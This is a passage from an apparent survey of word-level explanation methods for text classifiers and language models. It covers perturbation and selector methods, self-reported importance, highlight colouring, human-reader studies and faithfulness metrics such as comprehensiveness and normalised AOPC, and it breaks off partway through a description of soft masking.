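The bigger limitation is that swapping synonyms does not show what a word contributes. If "enjoyable" replaces "fun", the model should still answer "positive", so "fun" scores near zero even if it is the main reason for the answer. The method is better at finding cases where the answer depends on details that should not matter. In an example from Rauba and colleagues, a request for legal advice gets different answers when the person's name changes.

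In a clinical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect, which Rauba and colleagues take as confirmation that the model is stable. This is weak evidence, because 40 answers per prompt could easily miss moderate effects. They also compared how seven language models ranked the words of this prompt. The correlations between rankings ran from −0.07 to 0.44, with only 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. These figures reflect both real differences between models and sampling noise, which can't be separated without repeated runs of one model.

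The method is expensive too. A prompt of 50 different words, with three synonyms for each, takes 6,040 answers.

### Training a network to select words

Training a separate network to pick out the important words can avoid repeating this work for each new text. Hwang, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Explaining Black-Box Language Models*, train such a selector using only the language model's outputs. The selector also uses a graph of the text's linguistic structure, so that people can follow how the selected words fit together. They report that its selections preserve more of the information needed for the classification than those of earlier methods, including methods with access to gradients.

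An earlier conference paper by the same researchers, *Policy-based Word Subset Selection for Explaining Black-Box Language Models*, describes the basic procedure without the graph. A fixed language model turns each word into an embedding that reflects its context, and a small network turns the embedding into a probability of keeping the word. During training, the program draws a random selection from these probabilities, replaces all other words with a neutral word such as "the", and queries the black box. The loss is the black box's error on the correct label plus a penalty λ for each word kept. The program then uses REINFORCE to adjust the network so that low-loss selections become more likely.

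Suppose the replacement word has no effect on the small classifier, the correct label for "not bad, fun" is "positive", and the error is −ln p. The error plus a penalty of λ per kept word is 0.049 + 3λ for all three words and 0.127 + λ for "fun" alone. The best selection is all three words if λ is below 0.039, and "fun" alone if λ is somewhat larger. In the second case, the explanation omits "not", although deleting that word would reverse the prediction. The selection doesn't show whether a word supports or opposes the correct label, and it tends to leave out opposing evidence because removing it reduces the error.

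The researchers tested the selector on film reviews that the black box classified with 85.9 per cent accuracy from the full text. When all but a tenth of the words were replaced with "the", accuracy was 73.3 per cent with the selector's choices, 49.6 per cent with LIME's and 47.4 per cent with KernelSHAP's. The test favours the selector, which had trained on texts with the same kind of replacement. A review in which nine words out of ten are "the" is also far from natural text, although the paper presents this replacement as a way to keep inputs natural. The selector also trained with the correct labels, so it learned which words lead to the right answer. When the black box is wrong, these may not be the words that caused its mistake.

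Once trained, the selector needs no further queries to the black box, but training it takes many. With the paper's settings of 40 passes over the data and eight selections per text, training on 1,000 texts would take 320,000 queries.

### Asking the model which words mattered

The method that takes the least compute is to prompt the language model to list its most important words. This list is also generated text, so it is not guaranteed to match what produced the label. Horovicz and Goldshmidt included this method in their test with inserted words. When they prompted Llama 3 for importance scores, the inserted words scored 0.019 lower than the others, barely more than the 0.017 difference for random scores.

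AlMarri and colleagues compared the effects that language models stated for columns in financial records with measured effects. Four open language models predicted bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of professional licences from records written out as text. The researchers then gave each model the name of each numerical column and asked whether the column's impact on the task would be positive, neutral or negative. In half the trials, they also asked for a short reason.

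To measure the effects, they computed SHAP values on 250 records from each dataset. One loan application took about 440 queries. They correlated each column's values with its SHAP scores, and counted a correlation above 0.1 as a positive effect, one below −0.1 as negative, and anything in between as neutral. The table shows how often the stated and measured effects agreed, averaged over the three datasets. Random answers would agree 33 per cent of the time.

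| Model | Answer only | Answer with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Qwen's output described the column that mattered most to its bankruptcy predictions as having a positive effect, but higher values in that column clearly lowered its predicted probability. The same happened with Mistral. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models rely on associations with words such as "cash" or "profit" in the column names. They suggest replacing the names with neutral codes to reduce this bias.

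The wording of the question may explain some of the disagreement. A "positive impact on the classification task" could mean that high values raise the probability of bankruptcy, or simply that the column is useful. The study also covers only 47 columns and four fairly small models, and its questions were about columns in general, so it does not show how well a model can name the words behind its verdict on a particular text. Still, the results give no reason to accept a self-reported list without checking it. AlMarri and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that models' stated reasons can be plausible without reflecting their internal reasoning.

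Some self-reports are easier to check, such as counterfactual self-explanations, in which the model edits the text so that its own answer should change. If the model claims that deleting "fun" from "not bad, fun" would make its answer "negative", a user can test the claim by submitting "not bad". *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines such edits for ten models on film reviews and pairs of sentences, and compares them with passages that human annotators marked as relevant. This comparison tests whether the edits are plausible, not whether the model's claims about them are true.

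### A safety classifier that labels unsafe words

Developers can also train a classifier to label individual words as well as the whole text. LEG, a classifier by Islam and Surdeanu, detects unsafe requests to language models. One network turns the request into embeddings, which go to two small output layers. One layer labels the whole request as safe or unsafe, and the other does the same for each word.

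GPT-4o-mini supplied the word labels for training. Because language models tend to accept the assumption in a question, Islam and Surdeanu asked it about every request twice, once why the request was safe and once why it was unsafe. They used the word labels only if GPT-4o-mini gave the correct verdict both times, and kept only the words that appeared in both answers. For "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", they kept "hack" and "steal personal data". Between 66 and 86 per cent of the requests in the three datasets passed this check.

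The table extends the earlier comparison with SHAP to all three datasets and adds a network that only labels words. The F1 scores measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini's labels. All results use the larger models, each trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Method | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP on a separate safety classifier | 45.9 | 39.9 | 21.5 |
| Network that only labels words | 69.5 | 70.4 | 45.5 |
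| LEG | 79.6 | 75.8 | 66.0 |

The word-labelling network also beats SHAP by a wide margin, even though it does not explain any classifier's decision. It does this by learning to reproduce GPT-4o-mini's labels, which match human judgement only moderately. One person labelled 50 requests from each dataset, and their agreement with GPT-4o-mini had a Cohen's kappa between 0.44 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Many disagreements were about where a phrase ends, such as whether to label "kill" or "kill someone".

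Islam and Surdeanu tested faithfulness by masking the words that LEG most confidently labelled unsafe. After they masked three words per request, the larger model's F1 score for detecting unsafe requests fell from 87.8 to 37.8 on AEGIS2.0, but only from 88.0 to 77.7 on WildGuardMix. They conclude that the explanations are faithful. The fall on AEGIS2.0 suggests that the labelled words matter, but Islam and Surdeanu did not compare it with the effect of masking other words or the words that SHAP ranked highest. LEG's design does not guarantee faithfulness either, because the layer that classifies the request never receives the word labels.

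## From numbers to colours and what readers make of them

Whichever method computes the scores, a program still has to display them. Most programs use one colour for positive scores and another for negative ones, leave a score of zero white, and strengthen the colour as the score moves away from zero. If green marks support for the class and red marks evidence against it, the strength of a word's colour is

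|score| / M,

where M is the size of score that gets full colour. Both colours need the same M. If a program scaled them separately, "bad" in "not bad, fun" would get as strong a red for its Shapley value of −0.5 as the green that "fun" gets for +2.

### One scale per text or one for all

M can be the largest absolute score in the text itself or in a whole collection. The table shows the Shapley values of three texts coloured both ways. To include a text with almost no evidence, we add the word "plot" to the small classifier's vocabulary, where it adds 0.1 to the logit.

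| Text | Word | Score | Scaled within the text | Scaled across the three texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not bad, fun | not | +1.5 | 75% green | 50% green |
| | bad | −0.5 | 25% red | 17% red |
| | fun | +2.0 | 100% green | 67% green |
| bad, fun | bad | −3.0 | 100% red | 100% red |
| | fun | +2.0 | 67% green | 67% green |
| plot | plot | +0.1 | 100% green | 3% green |

When each text has its own scale, "plot" gets the strongest green, although the classifier gives this text a probability of only 0.52. A reader would think the classifier had found decisive evidence. On the shared scale, the word is almost white. Scaling each text separately also makes "fun" look weaker in the second text than in the first, although the word adds 2 to the logit in both.

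On a shared scale, one extreme score makes everything else pale. If another text contained a word that scored 12, "fun" would fall to 17 per cent and "bad" in the first text to 4 per cent, which few readers would notice. Scaling within each text is therefore better for comparing its words, and a shared scale is better for comparing texts. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) used a shared scale for an experiment with 150 sentences in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*. They divided every score by 0.405, the largest SHAP value in their data.

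Many programs also leave out the weaker words. *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (2026) describes a tool that rewords offensive comments in software communities. The tool takes the five words that LIME ranks highest, rescales their scores within the comment and applies a cut-off of 0.5. In the paper's example, "stupid" gets 1 and the next word, "your", gets 0.05, so the cut-off works well. But if the top word always gets 1, it passes the cut-off in every comment, however small its original score was.

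In that example, the lowest-scoring of the five words gets exactly 0. Rescaling so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1 is risky for signed scores because it moves the zero point. The scores for "not bad, fun" would become 0.8, 0 and 1, so "bad" would look neutral. If every word counted against the class, the word that counted against it least would get the strongest colour.

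Showing only the top words can hide opposing evidence too. The top two words in "not bad, fun" are both green, so the reader would not learn that anything counted against the class. Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, measure such a selection by its coverage, the share of the total absolute score held by the selected words. Coverage in this example is 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5 per cent, so even a selection with high coverage can leave out all the evidence on one side.

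### Chart labels in right-to-left scripts

Many tools also chart the scores, labelling each bar with its word. For languages written from right to left, these labels can be unreadable even when the scores are correct. In *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, from September 2026, Zia and Malik tested labels for SHAP and LIME charts in Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu. They trained simple classifiers on hateful and offensive posts and took 200 high-scoring words or word pairs in each language. They drew each one as a chart label, then used a text-recognition program to convert the image back to text.

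The character error rate is the number of single-character corrections needed to turn the program's reading into the original word, divided by the word's length. A rate of 0 means the program read the word correctly, and a rate near 1 means the label no longer conveys the word. The table gives the rates for two versions of Matplotlib, the library that draws the charts.

| Language | Default, 3.10.8 | Workaround, 3.10.8 | Default, 3.11.0 | Workaround, 3.11.0 |
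|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 |

The older version draws the letters in the wrong order and does not join those that should connect. Programmers commonly work around this by replacing each letter with a special character for its joined shape and then reversing the order. This fails for Urdu because the font for Nastaliq, the sloping style usually used for Urdu, does not contain those characters. Version 3.11.0, released in June 2026, orders and joins the letters itself, so if a program still uses the workaround, the text is reversed a second time without an error message.

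Zia and Malik offer a package that draws each label as an image, and its error rates are the same under both versions. The rate for Urdu is still 0.361, but the recognition program also had an error rate of 0.374 on larger, correctly drawn Urdu labels, so most of the remaining errors probably come from the program. The test involved no people and covered only chart labels, not colours behind running text. The package doesn't change chart layout, so bar charts still put the labels on the left, where someone reading from right to left reaches them last.

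### How readers judge coloured words

Readers who can see every word and colour clearly may still misunderstand the scores. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from English reviews. The words had red backgrounds whose strength supposedly showed how much each word had influenced a sentiment classifier. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model, giving 7,500 ratings in total.

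The scores were random, so any effect of the word itself on the ratings must come from the reader. In a real explanation, emotional words might get both higher scores and higher ratings, making it hard to tell whether readers were responding to the colour or to the word. Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts the ratings from the colour and from properties of the word and sentence, while allowing for participants who generally rate high or low.

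Colour strength had by far the largest effect, but other factors also mattered. The F statistic measures how clearly an effect stands out from random variation, not its size in rating points.

| Property | F | Effect on the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the colour | 728.9 | Stronger colours got higher ratings |
| Rank of the colour within the sentence | 4.4 | Words with a lower rank got lower ratings |
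| Length of the word | 4.2 | Ratings rose up to about eight letters, then fell |
| Place of the sentence in the series | 2.1 | Ratings rose as the experiment went on |
| Length of the sentence | 1.8 | Words in longer sentences got lower ratings |
| Sentiment of the word | 1.6 | Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings |

A word's position in its sentence had no significant effect on the ratings in English (p = 0.79), but it did in a second study, where 25 German speakers gave 3,750 ratings of sentences from a supposed fact-checking model. Capital letters also raised the ratings in the German study. The effects of word length, sentence length and place in the series appeared again, but that of the colour's rank did not.

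Participants' comments suggest why sentiment matters. One participant rated a full stop 3 despite its red background, because they could not see why it would be important. They were using their own reasoning instead of the model's. This habit is particularly harmful for sentence highlighting, because the most useful highlights are often those that look wrong. Other participants treated a very pale colour as different in kind from no colour, although the scores behind them were nearly the same.

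Schuff and colleagues then tried two corrections. The first uses the model of the ratings to predict which words readers will overrate or underrate, and makes their colours paler or stronger to compensate. The second replaces the colours with a small bar for each word, so that long words no longer get larger coloured areas. In a third study, 60 new participants rated 50 sentences with each correction and 50 with ordinary colours. This time the scores came from integrated gradients.

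The bars removed the effect of word length. The adjusted colours removed the drift during the experiment but introduced a different bias from word length. Neither correction removed the effect of the colour's rank. Bars are the safer choice because they leave the scores unchanged. Since all these displays used a single colour, the studies do not show how people read a mixture of green and red.

### The influence of neighbouring words

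Jacovi and colleagues asked whether the colour of one word affects how readers judge a neighbouring word. They repeated the rating task with Wikipedia sentences and a supposed fact-checking model. The saliency scores were random for 64 participants and SHAP values for another 36. They distinguished neighbours that form a common phrase with the rated word, such as "New" before "York", from those that do not.

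With random scores, a word looked less important next to a strongly coloured neighbour outside its phrase and more important next to a pale one. A left neighbour within the same phrase had the opposite effect on words of medium colour, making them look more important if it was strongly coloured and less important if it was pale. If this also happened with "not bad", a strong colour on "not" would make "bad" look more important than its own pale colour indicates.

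These effects are small and not very consistent. For random scores, the F statistic was 1.5 for left neighbours outside the phrase (p = 0.002) and 0.5 for left neighbours inside it (p = 0.038), compared with 581 for the word's own colour. With SHAP values, neither kind of left neighbour had a significant effect, but right neighbours within the phrase did (F = 1.1, p = 0.01). Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because SHAP values of adjacent words depend on one another. The experiments show that neighbours can influence readers, but they do not provide a way to predict the direction of the effect.

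The colours would be hard to correct without such a rule, and Jacovi and colleagues did not try. They instead question whether explanations should keep scoring single words. Colouring "not bad" as one block would avoid the problem within the phrase.

### Putting the scores into sentences

A program can also describe the scores in words. For "not bad, fun", a template might produce "The words 'fun' and 'not' were most important for the prediction 'positive'." Feldhus and colleagues compared such templates with coloured text and with descriptions written by GPT-3.5, which received every word with its score in brackets. The scores came from integrated gradients for two BERT classifiers, one for film reviews and one for news topics.

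Ten people with a background in computational linguistics read each text with one kind of explanation and guessed the classifier's prediction. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how easy the explanation was to understand.

| Display | Film: correct guesses | Film: when BERT was wrong | Film: ease | News: correct guesses | News: when BERT was wrong | News: ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured text | 90.8% | 74.5% | 4.35 | 79.8% | 70.2% | 5.02 |
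| Template | 87.5% | 63.9% | 4.67 | 79.5% | 69.4% | 4.90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.1% | 84.7% | 5.88 | 77.6% | 64.5% | 5.77 |

Participants found GPT-3.5's descriptions easiest to understand for both datasets, but the descriptions helped them guess the classifier's output better only for film reviews. For news, they did slightly worse than with coloured text. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show how much any of the displays helped, because people can often guess an accurate classifier's output just by reading the text.

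The GPT-3.5 descriptions were also sometimes wrong about the scores. They explained negative scores correctly in all of the news examples but in only 72.5 per cent of the film reviews, where a negative score is easy to confuse with negative sentiment. One description changed "good premise" to "bad premise". Templates avoid these errors because they copy the words and signs, but participants found them less helpful. A cautious design would use the template for the facts and keep the coloured text beside it, so that readers can check one against the other.

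A larger study from October 2026, *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* by Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, found that participants strongly preferred sentences to colours. The 166 participants saw two explanations of why a system had labelled a product review as fake or genuine: a highlight from relevance propagation and a short list of reasons written by a language model. On a scale from −2 (highlight much better) to +2 (list much better), the average was 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 0.83 for mental effort. The standardised effects ranged from 0.66 to 1.29, where 0.8 counts as large.

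However, the two explanations described different things. The highlight showed the classifier's word scores, while the language model was told to read the review, decide for itself whether it was fake, and give the kinds of reasons people had mentioned in interviews. Its reasons, such as a contradiction between two stories about a gift, might be good grounds for suspicion even if they played no part in the classifier's decision. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only perceived quality, not faithfulness. The result shows that people like reasons they recognise and that many found scattered coloured words arbitrary, but it is not evidence that turning the classifier's scores into sentences would have the same effect.

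People can also prefer an explanation that makes them worse at spotting errors. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed an AI system's predictions more often when a language model explained them. Much of the increase came from wrong predictions, and participants' overall accuracy did not change.

### Predicting what a model will do

A highlight that helps someone understand a classifier should also help them predict its output for new texts. The test texts must be shown without highlights, which might otherwise give away the answer. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), 30 crowdworkers studied 40 film reviews with highlights and then guessed a classifier's output for 20 more without them. Those who had seen LIME highlights were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for attention highlights and 75 per cent for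 random ones. With ten people in each group, the differences were not significant.

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, gave participants a better chance to learn. Their 173 crowdworkers studied classifiers that distinguish real from fake hotel reviews. People do this task only slightly better than random guessing, so it was harder to predict the classifier's output from common sense. Participants guessed the output for 20 training reviews and then edited each review to lower the classifier's confidence, watching the prediction and the highlights change as they typed. After every two training reviews, they did the same for a test review without highlights.

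The table shows the results for BERT, with about 25 people in each group. The last two rows are for groups who saw explanations from a simple linear model that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT. One group saw only the linear model's word weights as highlights, and the other also saw a list of the 20 strongest words for each class.

| Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Confidence reduced, with highlights | Confidence reduced, without highlights |
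|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 10.7 points | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 points | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 points | 10.4 points |
| Weights of the imitating model | 60.5% | 22.6 points | 14.9 points |
| Weights and list of strongest words | 55.7% | 29.9 points | 23.6 points |

No explanation significantly improved participants' guesses. Integrated gradients helped people edit the reviews while the highlights were visible, but not afterwards. LIME did not help at either stage, although participants paid attention to it. The LIME group made 57 per cent of their first deletions among the top fifth of highlighted words, compared with about 20 per cent expected by chance.

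The list of strongest words was much more useful. Participants who had seen it changed BERT's prediction in 31.6 per cent of the test reviews, compared with 12.4 per cent for those who had seen no explanation. This may be because a highlight shows only what mattered in one text, so readers must work out which words will matter in the next, while the list gives them those words directly. Anyone teaching people how a classifier behaves should therefore consider a summary over many texts, even if it comes from a simpler model.

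Arora and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation and found that none clearly helped people predict a text classifier's output once the explanations were removed. Participants in that study had trouble remembering what they had learned. Arora and colleagues mixed training and test reviews to reduce this problem, which makes their own negative result more convincing.

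Some studies use an easier test, in which people label a text from its highlighted words alone. *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024) proposes ranking methods by how often crowdworkers succeed. The test helps decide how many top words to display, but it favours methods that highlight words that make sense to people, so a method that correctly exposed "Posting" as a cue for atheism would do badly.

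### Making decisions and noticing errors

People who use a classifier usually care more about knowing when to trust it than about predicting its output. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 gave them a label that was right in 80 per cent of cases. Depending on the display, it also highlighted the passages that met the standards for good praise, gave its reasons in words, or did both.

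| Display | Tutors: correct | Others: correct | Tutors: seconds per task | Others: seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% | 71.4% | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| Label only | 70.3% | 74.2% | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Label and highlights | 70.7% | 76.2% | 11.1 | 12.6 |
| Label and reasons | 72.6% | 74.8% | 10.3 | 11.9 |
| Label, highlights and reasons | 72.9% | 76.8% | 11.9 | 12.1 |

Neither highlights nor written reasons significantly improved accuracy, and both made people much slower. Every group scored below the 80 per cent accuracy it would have reached by always accepting GPT-4's label. Written reasons made people more likely to follow a wrong label, while highlights had no significant effect on this.

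The highlights in this experiment were passages that GPT-4 selected, not scores computed from its behaviour, so the result applies only indirectly to LIME or Shapley values. The film-review experiment by Zafar and colleagues did use attribution scores, and its participants labelled reviews correctly most often when they saw no highlights.

Highlights can save time by helping people find the relevant part of a long text. In *HoT* (2025), a language model marked the facts in a question that its answer relied on. People checked the answers about 15 seconds faster with these marks. But the marks also made them more likely to believe an answer was correct, which misleads them when it is wrong. According to *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), an earlier study of text classifiers found that highlighted words increased people's trust in the predictions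 even when the words were random. So a product team can't take higher trust as a sign that its highlights work.

### Highlights as a debugging aid

The case for highlights is stronger when the reader is an expert looking for faults. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) used SHAP, which needed only the services' outputs, to investigate why commercial moderation services misclassify hate speech. Identity words such as "gay" and "jews" pushed OpenAI's service towards calling harmless text hateful, while positive words such as "lucky" and "health" pushed it towards missing real hate speech. The researchers used the scores to help sort the errors into types.

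An expert, such as a developer, can treat a highlight as a hypothesis and test it. If "gay" has a high score in a harmless sentence, the developer can replace it with another word, run the classifier again, and check many similar sentences. If the fault is real, the developer can add harmless examples with the same word to the training data. Crowdworkers and customers usually have neither the access nor the time to do this. It also matters less to a developer if some highlights are misleading, because the tests will expose them, whereas a moderator may act on a single highlight.

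Experts still need to look beyond the coloured words. Vitale and colleagues asked software practitioners about scores for the parts of a prompt used to generate code. Most found them useful, but one worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well and ignored the others. A developer checking a text classifier can make a similar mistake. In "great, superb", leave-one-out colours neither word, so a developer who investigated only coloured words would never test the two that decide the prediction.

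These examples come from researchers and developers describing their own work, without a comparison group. A controlled test would give two groups of developers the same faulty classifier, let both query it, show highlights to only one group, and count the faults each group found and fixed.

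## Testing whether the highlighted words drove the prediction

Readers' reactions cannot show whether a highlight is faithful, because readers can like a wrong explanation or distrust a right one. Researchers therefore test highlights on the classifier by removing the words that a method ranks highest, or keeping only those words, and recording how the target score changes.

### Removing the top words or keeping only them

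Comprehensiveness is the drop in the target score when the top-ranked words are missing. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top words)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the top words alone).

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depended on the highlighted words. Sufficiency, despite its name, is better when it is low, because those words alone then almost reproduce the original score.

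In "not bad, fun", leave-one-out ranks "not" first with +4, and the Shapley value ranks "fun" first with +2. If each method may pick one word, the logits are:

| Method | Top word | Logit without it | Comprehensiveness | Logit of the word alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | not | −1 | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| Shapley value | fun | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Leave-one-out does better on comprehensiveness and the Shapley value does better on sufficiency. Both rankings describe the classifier correctly. "Not" has a large effect in this text because it makes "bad" count as positive, but it has no effect on its own, whereas "fun" adds 2 to the logit regardless of the other words.

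Leave-one-out could not have lost the comprehensiveness test, because its top word is by definition the one whose removal lowers the predicted class's score most. Likewise, a method that scored each word by its logit in isolation would be certain to win the one-word sufficiency test. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) mentions the more general criticism that such tests are themselves ways of scoring words, so they may measure how closely a method resembles the test rather than how faithful it is.

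The result also depends on how many words count as "top". To avoid choosing a number, researchers often remove or add the words one at a time, most important first, as in the deletion and insertion tests described earlier for images. They then plot the target score or the accuracy after each step. The area under the curve should be small for a deletion curve and large for an insertion curve.

Edin and colleagues use the average drop over all N steps, which researchers call the AOPC (area over the perturbation curve):

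AOPC = (1/N) · Σ [f(x) − f(x without the first i words)],

where i runs from 1 to N. For comprehensiveness the program removes the highest-ranked words first, and for sufficiency it removes the lowest-ranked words first.

| Method and test | Order of removal | Logit after each removal | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, comprehensiveness | fun, not, bad | 1, −3, 0 | 3.67 |
| Leave-one-out, comprehensiveness | not, bad, fun | −1, 2, 0 | 2.67 |
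| Leave-one-out, comprehensiveness | not, fun, bad | −1, −3, 0 | 4.33 |
| Shapley value, sufficiency | bad, not, fun | 1, 2, 0 | 2.00 |
| Leave-one-out, sufficiency | bad, fun, not | 1, −1, 0 | 3.00 |

Leave-one-out appears twice for comprehensiveness because "bad" and "fun" tie at +2. If the software happens to remove "fun" before "bad", leave-one-out gets 4.33, the best result that any order can achieve. With "bad" before "fun" it gets 2.67, the second-worst. The Shapley value's 3.67 lies in between, so the program's rule for ties decides which method comes out ahead. (Reversing the tie makes no difference to leave-one-out's sufficiency.)

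Long texts have a different problem, which is that a poor ranking can still score well. Suppose only three words in a text of 100 matter and each accounts for a third of the total drop. A perfect ranking gets a comprehensiveness of 99 per cent of that drop. A ranking that puts the three words in 10th, 20th and 30th place still gets 81 per cent, because most of the steps come after all three words have been removed. A reader who looked at the ten most strongly highlighted words would find only one of the three.

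### Two early comparisons

Bodria and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on 100 texts each from SST (short film reviews), IMDB (long film reviews) and Yelp (business reviews). Each number below is the area under the classifier's accuracy curve. Columns A and B come from the two tests.

| Method | SST, A | IMDB, A | Yelp, A | SST, B | IMDB, B | Yelp, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.760 | 0.611 | 0.616 | 0.763 |
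| LIME | 0.620 | 0.648 | 0.771 | 0.634 | 0.599 | 0.751 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.630 | 0.600 | 0.757 | 0.614 | 0.645 | 0.752 |
| Gradient times input | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.759 | 0.585 | 0.632 | 0.748 |

The letters are necessary because the two versions of the survey by Bodria and colleagues swap the names of the tests. The 2021 preprint labels the A figures insertion and the B figures deletion, and the published version reverses the labels. On IMDB, LIME has the highest figure in A and the lowest in B, so it is the best of the four methods on both tests under the preprint's labels and the worst on both under the published version's.

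The main finding does not depend on the labels. If a method ranked the words at random, its deletion and insertion areas would be equal on average, because both curves would pass through random subsets of every size. A useful ranking should make the insertion area much larger than the deletion area. Here the two areas differ by less than 0.05 for every method and collection, and not always in the same direction. Because the figures vary widely between texts, each average has a standard error of roughly 0.015 to 0.033, and the benchmark gives little basis for ranking the methods.

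Bodria and colleagues call the performance of all four methods very poor and point out that removing a single word barely changes a text's meaning. That cannot fully explain the poor performance, because the curves continue until every word has been removed.

Atanasova and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2020, using three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, classifying film reviews, and classifying the sentiment of tweets. For each task they trained a convolutional network, an LSTM (a recurrent network that reads a text in order) and BERT, with five random seeds each. They masked from 0 to 100 per cent of the tokens in steps of 10, starting with the highest-scoring tokens, and measured how much performance fell.

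Gradient-based methods were the most faithful in this test. Atanasova and colleagues also averaged faithfulness and four other properties, including agreement with human annotators and the similarity of explanations for similar texts. Gradient-based methods had the best or second-best average in all nine combinations of task and network. This average needs careful reading, because random scores got 0.517 for BERT on film reviews, ahead of 0.481 for sampled Shapley values and 0.323 for replacing one token at a time.

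How a gradient was reduced to one number mattered more than which gradient method produced it. For BERT on tweets, gradient times input scored 0.754 with the L2 norm and 0.307 with the mean. The best configurations used the L2 norm, which has no sign, so they don't show whether a word counted for or against the prediction.

### Different classifiers, different ranges

Atanasova and colleagues also compared networks and found that seven of the nine explanation methods got their highest faithfulness scores on the convolutional network. They suggest that its simple structure is easier to explain. Edin and colleagues show that such comparisons are risky because the best and worst possible scores differ from one classifier to another.

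They begin with two linear models whose correct contributions are beyond dispute. The first multiplies its four inputs by 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second by 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. With all inputs set to 1, both models output 1, and multiplying each input by its weight gives a perfect explanation. Yet comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, only because the second puts more of its weight on fewer inputs.

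Interactions have a similar effect. An earlier section compared the small classifier with an additive one whose logit is 1.5·not − 0.5·bad + 2·fun. Both have the same Shapley values for "not bad, fun". These values describe the additive classifier perfectly but leave out the original classifier's interaction. Yet the explanation gets a better comprehensiveness score for the original classifier, 3.67 against 2.83.

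Edin and colleagues correct for this by measuring where a score lies between the limits for the same classifier and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible).

| Classifier | Lowest possible | Shapley ranking | Highest possible | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the interaction | 2.00 | 3.67 | 4.33 | 0.71 |
| Additive | 1.17 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 1.00 |

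After normalisation, the additive classifier correctly has the perfect score. (The printed formula in the paper subtracts the highest possible value in the numerator, which would make every score zero or negative. The paper's algorithm subtracts the lowest.)

Finding the exact limits requires checking every order of the words, and 12 words have about 479 million orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds up the orders one word at a time and keeps only the B most promising partial orders at each step. This takes about B·N² queries for a text of N tokens. With B = 5, BERT took about a minute on one graphics processor for a text of 100 tokens and about ten minutes for 512 tokens. Classifiers for one collection of news articles needed B = 1,000 before the limits settled. Edin and colleagues suspect that those classifiers react only when several words are removed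 together, and that such combinations are easy to miss when B is small.

They applied the correction to twelve language models and eight explanation methods. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and mediocre for the second. Normalisation often changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations. For comprehensiveness on the news articles, the rank correlation between the original and normalised orderings was only 0.25 for models, but 0.90 for explanation methods.

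When two methods explain the same prediction of the same classifier, their scores have the same limits, so normalisation cannot change which one scores higher. It can change their order only in an average over many texts, by giving some texts more weight than before. A developer choosing a method for one classifier can therefore usually skip normalisation. It is needed for comparing scores across models, for example to show that a new training technique makes models easier to explain. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies that had compared unnormalised scores across models.

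### Texts unlike any real ones

Even with normalisation, the target score may fall because removing words broke the text rather than because those words mattered. Explanations based on removal rules have the same problem. If a classifier called every broken text negative, almost any ranking of the words in a positive review would look comprehensive. The test therefore needs random word scores as a control. If a method does no better than random, the test gives no evidence that its highlighted words drove the prediction, however far the target score falls.

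Soft masking is an attempt to reduce the problem. Instead of removing the top words outright, it lets each word's score determine how likely the word is to survive. The procedure has four steps:

1. Convert the scores to numbers between 0 and 1.
2. To test sufficiency, keep each word's vector with a probability equal to its score, and otherwise replace it with zeros. To test comprehensiveness, keep it with a probability of one minus its score.
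3. Measure how far the model's output probabilities have moved, using the Hellinger distance, √(½ · Σ(√p − √p')²), where p and p' are the probabilities before and after.
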